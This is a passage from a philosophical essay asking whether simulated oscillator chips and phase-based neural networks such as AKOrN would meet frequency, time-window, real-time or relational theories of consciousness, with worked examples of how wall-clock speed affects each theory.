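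The wall-clock frequency also depends on how someone writes the program. *DROID* simulates ring-oscillator chips by jumping from one interaction between oscillators to the next, instead of calculating every voltage in between. Kumar and colleagues report that it ran 125 to 7,441 times faster than a detailed circuit simulation with similar accuracy, and that it produced a similar distribution of solutions to a real chip on 250 problems. The oscillators in *DROID* and the circuit simulation have the same simulated frequency, but by the wall clock they oscillate up to several thousand times faster in *DROID*. In a simulator that jumps between events, the wall-clock frequency can also vary during a run, because some simulated cycles take more calculation than others.

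A frequency theorist who accepts the stored phases as oscillations has to say that the slow simulation fails and that a computer 100 times faster would bring it up to 40 Hz. This is consistent, but it seems to make processor speed too important. A theorist who thinks brain rhythms matter because of their electric fields can reject both simulations, since neither computer reproduces those fields.

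If a simulation takes 10 seconds to run 100 milliseconds of simulated time, the window view would allow it under a rule that sets only a minimum length in seconds, but not under one that also sets a maximum of a few seconds. IIT applies its rule to the causal structure of the computer rather than to the simulated neurons, and its supporters argue that ordinary computers have very little φ whatever program they run. If one processor updates the oscillators one after another, Bennett's Chord raises a separate difficulty that a faster processor would not remove.

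A brain simulated at this speed could not catch a real ball, because R would fall from 3 to 0.03, but it could catch a simulated ball in a simulated garden that ran equally slowly.

For a relational theorist, the simulation's slowness makes no difference, but storing the phases as numbers might. The simulation preserves the relations between those numbers, so it has the right pattern if those relations are enough. If consciousness instead needs physical things that oscillate and influence one another directly, the simulation lacks the pattern at any speed. The same question applies to the specialized digital chip in *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Gonul and Taskin, 2026), even though it was built to emulate oscillators.

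### Networks that count in steps

Some artificial neural networks use phase to bind features without simulating any particular brain or chip. In 2024, Takeru Miyato, Sindy Löwe, Andreas Geiger and Max Welling introduced Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN). An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number. An AKOrN neuron is an arrow of fixed length that can rotate, and other neurons pull it towards or away from their own directions. With arrows in two dimensions and a simplified coupling, each step changes a neuron's phase roughly as follows:

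θ_i(n+1) = θ_i(n) + γ[ω_i + c_i sin(α_i − θ_i(n)) + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j(n) − θ_i(n))]

Here n is the step number, γ is the step size, and ω_i is the natural rotation. J_ij is the strength of the coupling from neuron j, which is learned in training. The input pulls the arrow towards the direction α_i with strength c_i. If the input shows the red ball and the blue van, the arrows of neurons that respond to parts of the ball can end up pointing one way and those of neurons that respond to the van another. Miyato and colleagues used such networks to find objects in images and to solve Sudoku puzzles.

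These neurons have no frequency in hertz until the network runs on a machine. If an arrow turns 36 degrees per step, it completes a cycle in 10 steps. It rotates at 40 Hz on a computer that performs 400 steps a second, and at 400 Hz on one that performs 4,000. If someone pauses the program after each step to inspect the arrows, the frequency might be one cycle an hour.

The frequency view therefore applies only to a particular run of an AKOrN network, not to the network itself. The same is true of a window fixed in seconds. A window can instead be a number of steps or cycles, which stays the same on every machine. A network that stops after 16 steps at 36 degrees per step has completed 1.6 cycles, and if it then starts afresh with a new image, nothing carries over. The real-time view barely applies to a still image, which stays the same however long the network takes. If the same network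 were connected to a camera on a moving robot, it would have to finish its steps before the scene changed.

Counting in steps can make sense even when a design is inspired by a brain rhythm with a known frequency. *Time-Division Multiplexing* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent inspired by recordings in which monkey neurons alternated between a visible image and a suppressed one about 15 times a second. The agent alternates between working on its task and reviewing alternatives. The paper specifies the share of steps the agent spends on each, and states that the 15 Hz rhythm sets no clock rate for it. The paper does not claim that the agent is conscious.

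AKOrN suits the relational view best, since its neurons bind features by their relative phases at any speed. But the binding may need little oscillation. If ω_i is zero for every neuron, the arrows can still turn towards one another, form groups and then stay where they are. The Complex AutoEncoder, which Löwe and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each unit a strength and a phase and can separate simple shapes by phase in a single pass. Nothing in that network repeats, so its "phase" is an angle that works as a label. If relational theorists count this as synchrony, they have to explain why the labels "object 1" and "object 2" would not work just as well. Otherwise, they still have to explain what oscillation adds.

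Kraikivski (2019), in *Systems of Oscillators Designed for a Specific Conscious Percept*, designed equations for oscillators that are related to one another in the same way as points in space, so that each oscillation can be worked out from all the others. He hypothesizes that a system that maintains such relations can experience the matching percept. The relations are between the amplitudes of the oscillations rather than their phases, and the equations don't specify time in seconds, so the oscillators could run at any speed.

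In his smallest example, two processes have to satisfy

p₁ = −p₂

Two pendulums do this if they swing equally far in opposite directions. Kraikivski could reply that a space with only two points is too simple to be a percept, but he would then need to say how many points are enough.
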